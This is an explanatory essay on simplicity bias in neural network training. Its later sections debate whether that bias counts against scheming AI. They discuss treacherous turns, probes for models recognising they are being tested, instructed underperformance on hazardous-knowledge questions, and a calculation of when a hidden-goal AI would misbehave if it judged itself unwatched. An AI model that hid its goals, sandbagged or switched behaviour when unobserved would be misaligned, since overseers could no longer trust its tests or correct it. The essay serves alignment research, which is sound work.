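A deep linear network has several layers of weights but no activation function. With two layers, it computes $f(x)=W_2W_1x$, a linear function of the input. Training is still nonlinear because the weight matrices are multiplied together.

The labels affect training through the average product of outputs and inputs, the matrix $\mathbb E[yx^\top]$. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into components, each linking one pattern across the input coordinates to one pattern across the output coordinates. The singular value $s$ is the strength of that link. The rank of a linear function is the number of components it uses, and a simple function here is one of low rank.

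Suppose the input coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Let $b$ and $c$ be the weights that the two layers give to one component, so that the network reproduces it with strength $a=bc$. For small steps on a squared loss,

$$\frac{db}{dt}=c\,(s-a),\qquad \frac{dc}{dt}=b\,(s-a),\qquad\text{so if } b=c,\quad \frac{da}{dt}=2a\,(s-a).$$

The strength grows exponentially at first and levels off at $s$. From a starting value $a_0$, it reaches half its final value after a time

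$$t=\frac{1}{2s}\,\ln\!\Bigl(\frac{s}{a_0}-1\Bigr).$$

The logarithm changes slowly, so the delay is roughly proportional to $1/s$. Saxe and colleagues derived this behavior in 2014.

For example, take two components with $s=2$ and $s=1$, and let all the weights start at 0.001. When the network has learned 99% of the stronger component, it has learned only 1.4% of the weaker one. A kernel with eigenvalues in the same ratio would have learned 90% of the slower pattern by the time it had learned 99% of the faster one. A wide linear network in the kernel limit would learn both components at the same rate here, because its eigenvalues depend only on the inputs, which vary equally in every direction.

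Labels therefore help determine which structure counts as coarse. Suppose a network learns the properties of two animals and two plants, with a separate input coordinate for each organism. Ten properties distinguish the animals from the plants, and one distinguishes the two animals from each other. The singular values for these two distinctions are 1.58 and 0.35, so the network takes about 4.5 times as long to learn the narrow distinction as the broad one. If ten properties distinguished the two animals instead of one, it would take only about 1.4 times as long.

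Given enough time, the linear network learns every component. The order affects the final function only if training stops early.

### From saddle to saddle

While a component is still small, the loss hardly changes because the network's weights are near a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions. The point where all weights are zero is a saddle because each layer's gradient contains the other layer's weights as a factor. Weights that start small stay near this saddle until the first component has grown. The loss then drops quickly, and the weights slow down again near another saddle, where the network has learned only that component.

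*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extends this explanation to many other networks. It defines a function as simple if the architecture can express it with few units. A unit may be a hidden neuron, a convolutional filter, or an attention head, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in a sequence. Simple functions are therefore those with low rank for linear networks and those with few kinks for ReLU networks.

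Their explanation starts from the fact that a wide network can compute the same function as a narrow one, for instance if its extra units are zero. If the narrow network's gradient is zero, so is the wide one's, and under mild conditions the wide network is then at a saddle. Redundant units can also stay redundant during training. For example, two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and act as one. A network of 100 units can therefore behave like a network of one or two for a long stretch of training.

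Zhang and colleagues identify two reasons why training from small random weights comes close to such arrangements. In linear networks, the weights of all the units grow fastest along the strongest component in the data, so the units end up nearly proportional to one another. In a simplified form of attention, a unit's growth rate depends on its own size, so the largest unit outgrows the rest. They illustrate this with the equation $dv/dt=v^2$, whose solution is $v(t)=1/(1/v_0-t)$. If one unit starts at 0.010 and another at 0.009, the second is only at 0.08 when the first reaches 1.

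These mechanisms imply different responses to changes in width or data, and simulations matched these predictions. Adding units barely changed the loss curve of a linear network. It shortened the attention model's plateaus, because with more random draws the largest starting values lie closer together. Making all the singular values equal removed every plateau except the first in the linear network, but only shortened the plateaus in the attention model.

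The argument about redundant units covers deep networks, but Zhang and colleagues analyze growth rates only for two-layer networks, partly by heuristic reasoning. Training must also start close to a redundant arrangement, and large random weights are almost never close to one. Networks with tanh units probably do not generally learn in stages. Their weights do become nearly rank-one early in training, but with tanh units, training does not preserve that arrangement. A linear network with a single output needs only one unit, so it has no intermediate stages.

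Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, calculated how long deep networks with smooth activation functions stay near the first saddle. If $r$ layers start with weights of size $\varepsilon$ and the rest start at ordinary size, this time is proportional to $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ for $r=2$ and to $\varepsilon^{-(r-2)}$ for $r\ge3$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, these factors are about 5 for two such layers, 100 for three and 10,000 for four. The calculation applies only if the target has some linear correlation with the inputs, which excludes any parity of two or more random bits.

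Rawal and DeWeese also found an exception to learning one thing at a time. When the network has a single output and the target is a sum of several nonlinear features, the network starts learning all the features together as it leaves the first saddle, in proportions that the target and the inputs determine in advance. At that stage, the network follows a single direction in the input space, to which every feature contributes.

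*Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) proves that, in these networks, the best direction for leaving the first saddle has low rank in the deeper layers. The largest singular value in layer $\ell$ is at least $\ell^{1/4}$ times any other, so in layer 16 it is at least twice as large. *SGD Learning on Neural Networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz) shows that training on the staircase functions that separate feature learning from kernels also moves between saddles, finding the relevant inputs in sequence.

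The weight matrices of networks in ordinary use behave somewhat similarly, even though these networks do not start from tiny weights. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) tracked the singular values of the weight matrices in an image classifier, an image generator, a speech recognizer and a language model. The largest singular values grew disproportionately, and the effective rank, which counts singular values according to their relative size, generally fell during training. Removing the smaller half of the singular values from every matrix except the last kept the loss close to the full model's. Middle layers kept a higher rank when Yunis trained networks on random labels instead of true ones. However, these findings are about the weights, and a nonlinear network with low-rank weights can still compute a complicated function.

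### Averages first, then finer statistics

Small initial weights also favor some statistics of the data over others. Expanding the output of one hidden unit in powers of its weights $w$ gives

$$v\,\sigma(w\cdot x)\approx v\Bigl[\sigma(0)+\sigma'(0)\,(w\cdot x)+\tfrac12\sigma''(0)\,(w\cdot x)^2+\dots\Bigr].$$

The linear term makes $w$ grow in the direction $\mathbb E[yx]$. For two equally common classes with labels $+1$ and $-1$, this is half the difference between the average inputs of the classes. The quadratic term brings in $\mathbb E[y\,xx^\top]$, which compares how pairs of coordinates vary together in each class. Its effect on $w$ has an extra factor of $w$, so it is tiny at first. Zhang and colleagues note that, in general, early training follows the lowest-order term for which the data provide a signal.

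In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2023), Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt report this order in image classifiers and call it a distributional simplicity bias. Their networks first classify images by means and covariances and only later use higher-order statistics. A classifier is simpler in this sense if it uses lower-order statistics. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024), Belrose and colleagues report the same progression in image and language models. For text, the low-order statistics are the frequencies of single tokens and short token sequences. Early in training, their networks did well on synthetic data that shared only the low-order statistics of the real data. They later lost this ability, so an early preference can disappear by the end of training.

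Vasudeva and colleagues measured simplicity by sensitivity, meaning how readily the output changes when a small part of the input changes at random. They found that transformers learn less sensitive functions than several other architectures do. For functions of bits that output $+1$ or $-1$, one can compare sensitivity with the kernel's measure exactly. Write the function as a weighted sum of parities with weights $c_S$. The average number of bits whose reversal would change the output is then

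$$\sum_S |S|\,c_S^2,$$

the average degree of the parities, weighted by the squares of their coefficients.

The parity of all the bits is far from simple by both measures, but the measures can rank other functions differently. With 999 bits, the parity of three particular bits has a sensitivity of 3 and the majority vote of all 999 has a sensitivity of about 25, so the three-bit parity is much simpler by that measure. But the majority vote is much easier to learn with the kernel of a fully connected network, because linear terms make up 64% of the majority vote and none of the three-bit parity. Evidence that transformers favor low sensitivity is therefore not evidence that they share the kernel's ranking.

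### When one feature explains every label

Learning simple features first has more serious consequences when those features alone predict every training label. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built data sets in which several features each predict the label perfectly. (This is a different group from the Shah and colleagues who studied goal misgeneralization.) They measured a feature's complexity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible using that feature alone. A linear feature needs one piece, because a single threshold separates the classes. In a "5-slab" feature, the classes alternate across five regions, so the boundary needs four pieces.

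Shuffling a feature's values across the test examples breaks its connection with the label, which shows whether a trained network used that feature. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the slab features at once had no effect, even when there were 249 of them and only one linear feature. The networks could learn the slabs, since they reached 100% accuracy with the same number of examples when the linear feature was removed.

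A version with three slabs shows why. The slab feature is 0 for one class and equally likely to be $-1$ or $1$ for the other, so its average product with the label is zero. It therefore gives a network with small weights no first-order signal, and the network fits the labels with the linear feature before a higher-order signal can grow. Shah and colleagues proved that in a two-layer ReLU network with $d$ inputs, the weights on the linear feature grow to roughly $\sqrt d$ times those on the slab feature. This holds even if the linear feature separates the classes by a much smaller distance.

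Their best-known experiment used images with a handwritten MNIST digit in one half and a CIFAR-10 photograph in the other. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. They trained four standard convolutional networks on 50,000 of these images, and all four relied entirely on the digit. Replacing the photographs at random left the networks' outputs essentially unchanged, though one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had to rely on the photographs. Neither ensembles nor training on deliberately perturbed inputs made networks use the complex features.

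The experiment does not show which property made the digit the simpler feature. Shah and colleagues treated the digits as the counterpart of the linear feature, but they did not count the pieces of a decision boundary in these images. The digits also have high contrast and vary much less than photographs. A boundary with fewer pieces, the high contrast or the lower variation could explain the preference.

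Yunis trained a four-layer fully connected network on the same task and extracted the three strongest input directions of each weight matrix. He then trained again from new weights, without letting training use those directions, and repeated this for many rounds. He tested each network by swapping the digits or the vehicles. In the early rounds, swapping the digits raised the error rate to nearly 100%, while swapping the vehicles made no difference. In later rounds, swapping the vehicles raised the error rate above 70%. In the first network, the two strongest directions in the first layer looked like detectors for the two digits. Later networks used finer and finer curves in the digits before they used the vehicles.

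So the network could use the photographs, but only after losing access to many ways of reading the digits. With larger image classifiers, however, ensembles trained this way did no better than ensembles of independently trained networks. Yunis suggests that a network can satisfy the restriction by encoding the same information in a technically new direction.

### More data can change the preferred feature

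The digits and vehicles both predicted the labels perfectly. In practice one feature often predicts better than another, and the choice between them can depend on the amount of data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model it as a choice of the shortest description of the training labels. A predictor $p$ costs $L(p)$ bits to describe and wastes an average of $D(p)$ further bits on each label, so its total cost for $N$ examples is

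$$L(p)+N\,D(p).$$

The more complicated of two predictors becomes the cheaper one when

$$N>\frac{L(p_{\text{complex}})-L(p_{\text{simple}})}{D(p_{\text{simple}})-D(p_{\text{complex}})}.$$

For example, if recognizing a shape takes 900 more bits than recognizing a color but saves 0.3 bits on each label, the switch from color to shape should come at 3,000 examples.

Marty and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, where the task was to say whether a digit was below or above 5. They gave the digits colors that partly predicted the answer and hid highly predictive watermarks in the last column of pixels. To use the watermarks, a network had to memorize a bank of arbitrary patterns. In one set of experiments, networks relied on color when data were scarce and on the digit's shape when data were plentiful. In another, they moved from the shape to the watermarks as the data increased, and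 a larger bank of patterns delayed the switch. Across all the configurations, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. The networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden change.

With more data, the networks stopped relying on the unreliable color, but with still more, they also stopped relying on shape, the feature the experimenters wanted. A designer therefore cannot assume that a larger training set will move a network closer to the intended feature.

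Kolmogorov complexity cannot be computed, so Marty and colleagues estimated "bits to describe" by training networks on one feature at a time and adding up the extra prediction error each network made before it learned the feature. On this measure, a predictor is simple if this kind of network learns it from few examples. The high correlation shows that learning curves from training on each feature separately can predict which one a network will use when they appear together, but it is not evidence that networks prefer features with short descriptions in words or code.

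The same reasoning may explain a puzzling result in the slab experiments. Shah and colleagues made the linear feature uninformative for 10% of examples, which limited its accuracy to 95%, and added slab features that were perfectly predictive. The networks still used only the linear feature and scored about 95% on test data, even though they had enough examples to learn the slabs when the linear feature was absent. A label takes 1 bit to encode when the linear feature is uninformative, so switching to the slabs would save only 0.1 bits per label on average. If a network needs $n_0$ examples to learn the slabs from scratch and uses about 1 extra bit on each, it should switch only when it has about $10n_0$ examples. Neither group tested this prediction.

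### The optimizer changes what comes first

The theory of saddles and stages so far assumes gradient descent. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) examines Muon, a newer optimizer that developers have adopted for its speed, including for the language model DeepSeek-V4. Before each step, Muon sets all the nonzero singular values of a weight matrix's gradient to approximately 1, so that the weights move as far in weak directions as in strong ones. Spectral gradient descent is a simplified version that sets them to exactly 1 and doesn't use momentum.

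Under spectral gradient descent, the weights $b$ and $c$ for each component of the two-layer linear network grow at a constant speed. Starting near zero, the component's strength is $a=t^2$, which reaches its target $s$ at time $\sqrt s$. If two components have $s=2$ and $s=1$, they grow together until $t=1$, when the weaker one is fully learned and the stronger one is half learned. Gradient descent would finish the stronger one first. Dragutinović and colleagues proved a similar result for a simplified attention model, in which gradient descent learns one head at a time and spectral gradient descent learns all of them at once.

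They then trained convolutional networks on handwritten digits with an added bright pixel whose position also revealed the digit. When the pixel was moderately bright, SGD relied on the digit's shape for much longer than Muon did. After training, the SGD network relied more on the shape and the Muon network relied more on the pixel. As the pixel became brighter, the advantage shifted from SGD to Muon. The rule "look for the bright pixel" is short at any brightness, so its length cannot explain the change.

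Another experiment tested whether networks learn structure shared by several tasks. A linear network translated between seven input formats and seven output formats, each with its own encoder or decoder, through a common middle layer. Training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations, and both SGD and spectral gradient descent fitted these perfectly. The network trained with SGD also handled the 35 untrained combinations, and its middle layer had rank about 4, the minimum the task required. The network trained with spectral gradient descent had a higher-rank middle layer and failed on most of the untrained combinations.

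A small transformer showed a similar difference when trained to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, $-1$ and $-3$. With SGD, it could count in steps of $-2$ nearly as well as in steps of 2, but with Muon it did poorly on steps of $-2$.

However, Muon does not make a network use every available feature. Yunis trained networks with Muon on the images of digits and vehicles, and they still ignored the vehicles. Muon can amplify a weak direction only if the gradient contains one, and the networks may have fitted the labels using the digits before the vehicles produced a useful signal.

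Dragutinović and colleagues did not test large models, and they point out that nobody yet knows how to train at large scale with plain SGD, because training becomes unstable. Results from SGD on small networks are therefore weak evidence about the biases of today's language models, most of which were trained with other optimizers.

### Does the order of learning determine the final function?

In a kernel trained to zero error, the eigenvalues set both the order of learning and the final function. Feature-learning networks follow a roughly similar order. They usually learn patterns with a strong, low-order relation to the labels before weak or complex ones. Unlike the kernel's ranking, this order also depends on the labels, the size of the initial weights and the optimizer.

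After a network learns its first pattern, further learning depends on how much error remains, because the gradient on each example is proportional to its remaining error. With the cross-entropy loss, once the network gives the right answer a probability of 99.9%, the example's gradient at the output is only a thousandth of what it would be if the network were confidently wrong. If the first feature explains every label, as the digits did, little gradient remains for learning a second, and an early preference can become permanent. If the feature gets some examples wrong, their gradients continue to improve the network, and enough data can reverse the preference.

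In the example of the seven formats, two networks with the same architecture fitted the same training data perfectly but disagreed on inputs outside it because their optimizers had taken different paths. To predict how a trained network will behave when two features conflict, one therefore has to know which feature it would learn first, how often that feature was wrong in training, how much data there was, and which optimizer the developers used.

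## Does a bias toward smooth functions count against a hidden goal?

A bias toward smooth functions is weak evidence against a hidden goal. The bias makes a network less likely to learn a sudden change of behavior that the training data doesn't require. But whether a change is sudden depends on the features the network already has, and a network that can plan might produce the change without having learned it separately.

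### The argument

In their February 2024 essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope argue that the bias toward low-frequency functions counts against the sudden switch from good behavior to betrayal that scheming requires, often called a treacherous turn. The schemer's only signal to switch would be a subtle cue that it is outside the test environment and could succeed. A function whose output changes so much after such a small change in input has a high frequency, so training should rarely produce one.

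The conclusion follows only if large language models have the bias and scheming requires an abrupt change. The word "change" must also mean the same in both claims, and the bias must affect behavior on inputs that never occurred in training.

The evidence that networks have this bias comes mostly from simple settings. *Spectral Bias in Practice*, by Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, says researchers had observed it primarily in theoretical models and simplified experiments, and proposes ways to measure it in modern image classifiers. The bias also depends on the architecture. According to *Neural Redshift* (2024), replacing ReLU units with periodic functions, Gaussians or wavelets shifts the bias toward higher frequencies. This can help when a network is trained to store a single image by mapping each pixel's coordinates to its color, because a low-frequency bias blurs the sharp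 details. Language models use more typical activation functions, so they may well have the usual bias, but smoothness is hard even to define for strings of words.

Scheming requires an abrupt change, but so do many tasks that developers train models to do. Changing one digit of an addition problem changes the answer, and adding "not" to an instruction can reverse what a helpful assistant should do. Networks learn such distinctions because a smoother function that ignores them would fit the training data poorly. The bias can therefore count only against abrupt changes that are not needed to fit the data.

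### A switch that depends on ten bits

AISafety.info's introductory article *What are inductive biases* repeats the argument. A commenter there found the argument too vague, because it is unclear how to build high-level concepts out of low-frequency pieces and then judge the frequency of the result. The commenter found claims that maximizing utility has a "low description length" about as hand-wavy.

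A small example shows how much the answer depends on the measure and on the representation. Let a policy receive 100 bits, each $+1$ (on) or $-1$ (off), with all inputs equally likely. The policy outputs $+1$ unless ten particular bits are all on, when it outputs $-1$. The product of the ten factors $(1+x_i)/2$ is 1 if all ten bits are on and 0 otherwise, so

$$f(x)=1-2\prod_{i=1}^{10}\frac{1+x_i}{2}=1-\frac{1}{512}\sum_{S}\chi_S(x),$$

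where the sum runs over all 1,024 subsets of the ten positions, including the empty one. The constant term is therefore $511/512$, and each of the other 1,023 parities has a coefficient of $-1/512$. The squares of all the coefficients, the function's spectral energy, add up to 1. The constant term accounts for 99.6% of it.

This policy is almost the same as always answering $+1$ by any measure that averages over inputs. The two disagree on one input in 1,024, so a training set of 1,000 random inputs has a 38% chance of containing none on which they disagree. Flipping a random input bit hardly ever changes the output.

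A kernel norm divides each squared coefficient by an eigenvalue, which can make the remaining 0.4% enormous. Suppose that the eigenvalue is 1 for the constant and falls by a factor of 100 with each additional degree, roughly as it does for wide networks on 100 bits. The squared norm is then about

$$\frac{1}{512^2}\sum_{k=0}^{10}\binom{10}{k}100^k=\frac{101^{10}}{512^2}\approx4.2\times10^{14}.$$

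| Policy | Average number of bits whose reversal changes the output | Squared norm |
|---|---|---|
| Always $+1$ | 0 | 1 |
| Copy one bit | 1 | 100 |
| Ten-bit switch | 0.02 | $4.2\times10^{14}$ |
| Ten-bit switch, given a feature for "all ten on" | 0.02 | at most 100 |

A fixed kernel could not learn the switch properly even if the training labels showed it. Parities of degree 5 or more hold 62% of the switch's energy outside the constant term. On 100 bits there are about 75 million parities of degree 5 and far more of each degree from 6 to 10, so from a million examples the kernel can learn at most 1.3% of any one of them.

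Now suppose the network already has a feature $z$ that is $+1$ when all ten bits are on and $-1$ otherwise. The policy is then simply $f=-z$, a linear function of one feature. If we add $z$ to the inputs of the same kernel, the squared norm falls from $4.2\times10^{14}$ to at most 100, though the policy's behavior is exactly the same. Such a feature need not be elaborate, because a single ReLU unit can compute the whole switch:

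$$f(x)=1-2\max\bigl(0,\;x_1+\dots+x_{10}-9\bigr).$$

The ten bits sum to 10 when all are on and to at most 8 otherwise, so the unit is active only in the first case.

The example shows that measures of smoothness can disagree, but it is not a model of scheming, which involves much more than recognizing a pattern. It also shows that the low-frequency argument needs a claim about a network's features as well as one about its raw inputs. If the kernel has adapted during training, a cue that looks subtle to a person can produce a large change in the network's features. However, the switch affects so few inputs that something else would have to lead training to develop a feature for the cue.

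### Do language models have a feature for being tested?

Language models carry internal signals that separate tests from ordinary use. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, looked for such a signal in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They took questions such as whether the model was being evaluated, filled in "yes" or "no" as the answer, and recorded the model's activations in each case. The average difference between the two cases gave them a direction in activation space. They scored new prompts by how far the resulting activations lay along this direction, a method called linear probing.

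They measured the probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random test prompt as more test-like than a random deployment prompt. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Their probe reached 0.816 at layer 23 of 80, though nobody had explicitly trained the model to tell test prompts from deployment prompts. A random direction scored 0.517, and a rule based on prompt length scored 0.584.

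Benchmarks have a recognizable format, though, and a probe may detect that format rather than whether the model is being tested. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, had a language model rewrite ordinary user requests as multiple-choice questions and other benchmark-style problems. A probe trained in the usual way, to distinguish benchmark questions from chat messages, classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests. When she trained a probe on tests and ordinary requests in both formats, this error rate fell to 7.2%. The model may therefore represent whether it is being tested separately from format, but the evidence is weak. She studied one model with 8 billion parameters, and her informal "tests" were opening lines from a dialogue dataset, which the probe could have recognized by their style.

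The signal may arise before developers train a model to behave well. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found such a signal in each of six open models, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. In the Olmo3 models, whose intermediate versions are public, a linear probe could already separate test prompts from deployment prompts after pretraining. Fine-tuning on example responses then strengthened the signal. This matters for the low-frequency argument because a network might acquire the feature just by learning to predict text, without any reward for scheming. But the test and deployment prompts came from different collections, so the doubt about format applies here too.

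In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 37 open models classify transcripts as tests or real use. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Rewriting the prompts could push the models' classifications below chance, while probes of their activations still scored above 0.98.

A schemer would also have to use the signal, and the evidence that models do so is mixed. Average compliance with harmful requests fell from 18.0% to 12.2% when Nayan and colleagues told 35 models that the situation was real, and to 13.2% when they said that a grader would assess the response. A schemer should be more careful when graded than when it believes the situation is real, but these models became more careful in both cases.

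Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the probe's signal had a causal role by instructing their model to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, whereas adding a sentence about being deployed to the prompt recovered 83%. They suggest that the model was not using this signal when it underperformed. Heidari and colleagues, however, found that pushing the activations toward the test side made several models more likely to write that they were being tested.

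These probes are also much less reliable than the perfect feature in the ten-bit example. With an AUROC of 0.816, the probe ranks a test prompt below a deployment prompt almost one time in five. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the best of ten probes reached a median of only 0.661 across four benchmarks at predicting whether a model would emit a marker, and several directions derived from contrasting prompts did no better than chance. A schemer that acted on signals this noisy would often reveal itself during a test. It would also need to recognize a real opportunity, which takes more than noticing that a prompt doesn't look like a benchmark.

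Still, developers can train language models to behave one way when a cue is present and another way when it is absent. A bias toward low-frequency functions of the raw text evidently doesn't prevent a model from learning such a switch when fitting the training data requires it.

### What smooth learners do away from the data

If a schemer and an aligned model behave identically throughout training, a bias toward smooth functions can favor one over the other only because of how they behave on new inputs. Smooth functions can continue in different ways beyond the training data. If a kernel's similarity fades with distance, its predictions far from the data return to a default value, because no training example is similar enough to affect them. A wide ReLU network's predictions continue in straight lines instead.

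The reason is that a hidden ReLU unit has one kink. As an input $t v$ moves outward from the origin in a fixed direction $v$, each unit receives $t\,(w\cdot v)+b$, which changes sign at most once as $t$ grows. Beyond that point the unit is either off or linear in $t$. A network with finitely many units must therefore become linear eventually, but we can't tell from this alone how soon.

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proved that the same happens in the kernel limit for networks with one hidden layer, and that the slope approaches its final value with an error of order $1/t$. In experiments with networks of various widths and depths, the outputs became almost linear as soon as the inputs left the range of the training data, with straight lines explaining more than 99% of the variation. The networks therefore failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root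 functions.

A straight line is as smooth as a function can be, but extending one can still lead to an abrupt reversal of behavior. AISafety.info gives the example of someone who records their energy level for a few days, joins the points with straight lines and extends the last line. If their energy was falling at the end, the prediction falls forever. Similarly, suppose a network cooperates when its output is positive, and this output falls from 1 to 0.9 over the training range. If it keeps falling at the same rate, it reaches zero at ten times that range, and the network stops cooperating.

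Deployment is probably more like meeting a new combination of familiar features than like moving far along a ray. Xu and colleagues also studied this case, and proved that a wide ReLU network recovers a linear function everywhere if there are enough training inputs and they cover every direction. When they held one input coordinate constant in training, the networks extrapolated badly. Their example is an image collection in which camels appear only in deserts. A cue that the AI could safely misbehave might be such a coordinate, with the same value in every training input.

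### The best defense of the argument

The low-frequency argument is most convincing when nothing in the training data supports a switch. In the kernel limit, if a new input has positive similarity to every training input and every correction pushes toward cooperation, then every correction also pushes the new output toward cooperation, so nothing in training would lead a smooth learner to build the switch.

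The kernel on seven bits makes this concrete. Suppose one bit is a cue that is on in all 64 training inputs, and the label is always $+1$. Because nothing distinguishes the cue from a constant, kernel regression divides the credit between them in proportion to their eigenvalues. With Bietti and Mairal's ReLU kernel, these are 0.393 for the constant and 0.143 for a single bit. The learned function is

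$$f(x)=0.73+0.27\,x_{\text{cue}},$$

which equals 1 when the cue is on and about 0.47 when it is off. The network still leans toward cooperating without the cue. A policy that reversed completely, $f=x_{\text{cue}}$, would fit the training data equally well, but its squared norm is 2.75 times that of always answering $+1$.

This is a point in favor of Belrose and Pope, but the protection weakens as more cues change together. The same calculation gives an output of 0.19 if two always-on bits switch off at once, 0.04 if three do, and $-0.03$ if four do. These outputs are all close to zero, and none is a strong reversal, so we cannot tell from them how a more complicated system would act. Deployment usually differs from training in many ways at once, so smoothness gives less guidance in the cases that matter most.

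The defense also assumes that training never rewards anything like the switch. But developers train models to treat tests, hypothetical requests and real emergencies differently, which could strengthen the features a schemer would rely on. Nayan and colleagues found that instruction tuning raised the AUROC of models' own judgments about whether they were being tested by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family. Although this tuning doesn't train models to scheme, test-like and real situations would be less similar in the resulting kernel, so good behavior in one would carry over less to the other.

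### A planner need not learn the switch separately

The strongest reply to the defense concerns an AI that can already plan. A commenter on the essay accepted that a randomly chosen policy is unlikely to be capable of effective deception. But people who worry about powerful AI already assume that training has produced systems capable of long-term planning and deception, and the commenter argued that under this assumption, it no longer matters how improbable those abilities were at the outset.

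A short calculation shows how planning could create an abrupt change. Suppose an AI has a hidden goal, and misbehaving would gain it $G$ if nobody is watching and cost it $L$ if somebody is. If $p$ is the probability it assigns to being unwatched, misbehaving has an expected value of

$$pG-(1-p)L,$$

which is positive only when $p>L/(G+L)$. With $G=1$ and $L=99$, the threshold is 0.99. The expected value is $-1$ at $p=0.98$ and $+0.5$ at $p=0.995$. It changes smoothly, in fact linearly, as the evidence accumulates, but choosing the better option turns it into an abrupt switch.

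Training could teach this kind of comparison through ordinary tasks, such as deciding whether a risky shortcut is worth taking. The AI could then apply it to its own situation without having seen an example of a treacherous turn. Its behavior changes abruptly when described as a map from text to actions, but not when described as pursuit of a goal, because the AI was choosing whatever best served that goal all along.

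The reply covers how an AI with a hidden goal could come to act on it, but not why training would give it that goal. An equally capable planner with the intended goal would make the same comparison and find nothing to gain from betrayal. The bias could still count against hidden goals if it affected which goal a planner acquired. Showing that it does would require an argument about how networks represent goals, and Belrose and Pope's claim about frequency doesn't include one.

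The commenter grants that deception takes more computation than honesty, even for a capable planner, because the AI has to keep track of both the truth and the story it is telling. If training favors computations that take less work, this is evidence against scheming, though the commenter thinks the evidence might be infinitesimal. Nobody has measured how this extra computation compares with any advantages a schemer's goal might have.

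### Are deep networks really shallow?

Belrose and Pope also write that modern deep networks are ensembles of shallower ones. A schemer, they suggest, has to work through a long chain of if-then steps, and a shallow network would struggle to do that.

The ensemble picture comes from the way modern networks connect their layers. Each block adds its result to its input instead of replacing it, so a signal can pass through a block or skip it. If the blocks were linear functions $G_1$ and $G_2$, two of them in a row would compute

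$$(1+G_2)(1+G_1)x = x+G_1x+G_2x+G_2G_1x,$$

a sum over every route through the network. Only the last term uses both blocks. A network with 80 such blocks has $2^{80}$ routes, and about 98% of them pass through between 30 and 50 blocks. That is shorter than 80 but hardly shallow, so the claim needs the further premise that the shortest routes do most of the work. Real blocks are also nonlinear, which makes the expansion an approximation at best.

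Even if the claim is correct, it limits only what a network can work out in a single pass, and language models now often write out their reasoning step by step. A model produces one token (a word or part of a word) in each pass and reads it as part of its next input, which carries a result from the last layer back to the first. A model with 80 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can therefore perform up to 80,000 layers of computation in sequence. A chain of if-then steps too long for one pass could easily fit into a page of written reasoning.

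Recognizing a cue may not take much depth, though the planning would still need the long chains. The switch in the ten-bit example needs only one hidden unit, and Nguyen and colleagues' best probes read the test signal from layers in the first third of the model. Written reasoning doesn't seem to help much with recognition either. Nayan and colleagues tested the Qwen3 models that can reason in writing before they answer, and found no significant difference in how well the models detected tests with this mode on or off.

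If a schemer did have to plan in writing, its developers could catch it more easily by reading the plan, but this safeguard depends on how much the writing reveals. Heidari and colleagues had another language model judge whether responses showed awareness of being tested, and in every model at least 93.9% of responses showed none. Their probe's rating of how test-like a prompt was also had almost no relation to whether the response mentioned a test. A model can therefore have an internal signal that doesn't appear in its text, though none of the models in the study had been shown to use this signal for a hidden plan.

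## Can kernel theory supply the probabilities that counting arguments need?

Kernel theory can supply these probabilities for small models whose possible behaviors we can list, but not yet for scheming, because nobody knows how to define scheming functions in terms that kernel theory uses. Counting arguments need these probabilities because a large number of possible schemers matters only if training is roughly as likely to produce a given schemer as a given non-schemer.

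### The strict argument and the hazy one

Carlsmith illustrates what he calls the strict counting argument with a model that developers reward for collecting gold coins. A non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward. It may value the gold coins, something that nearly always accompanies them in training, or the reward itself. A schemer could value paperclips, staples or happiness over all of time, since any of these goals could give it a reason to perform well now to gain power later. In this sense there are more high-scoring schemers than high-scoring non-schemers, so other things equal we should expect SGD to select a schemer.

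He hesitates to accept it because it seems to assume that SGD is equally likely to select any individual model, when SGD might favor one class of models over another. He compares this with guessing where Bob ate dinner. If a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, treating all restaurants as equally likely makes Chinese food ten times as likely as Mexican. But Bob may prefer Mexican food, and if we don't know his tastes, we may be inclined to treat the two cuisines as equally likely instead.

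Carlsmith does endorse a looser argument, which he calls the hazy counting argument. He reasons that there seem to be lots of ways for a model to become a schemer and still get high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have some further reason to think training won't select a schemer. The number of goals still matters, though no formula turns it into a probability. For example, Carlsmith would not give significant weight to the possibility that a model performs well because it wants its developers to get raises, since so few goals lead to it. He admits that the argument is unprincipled and says he would love to see it broken into parts that people could analyze separately.

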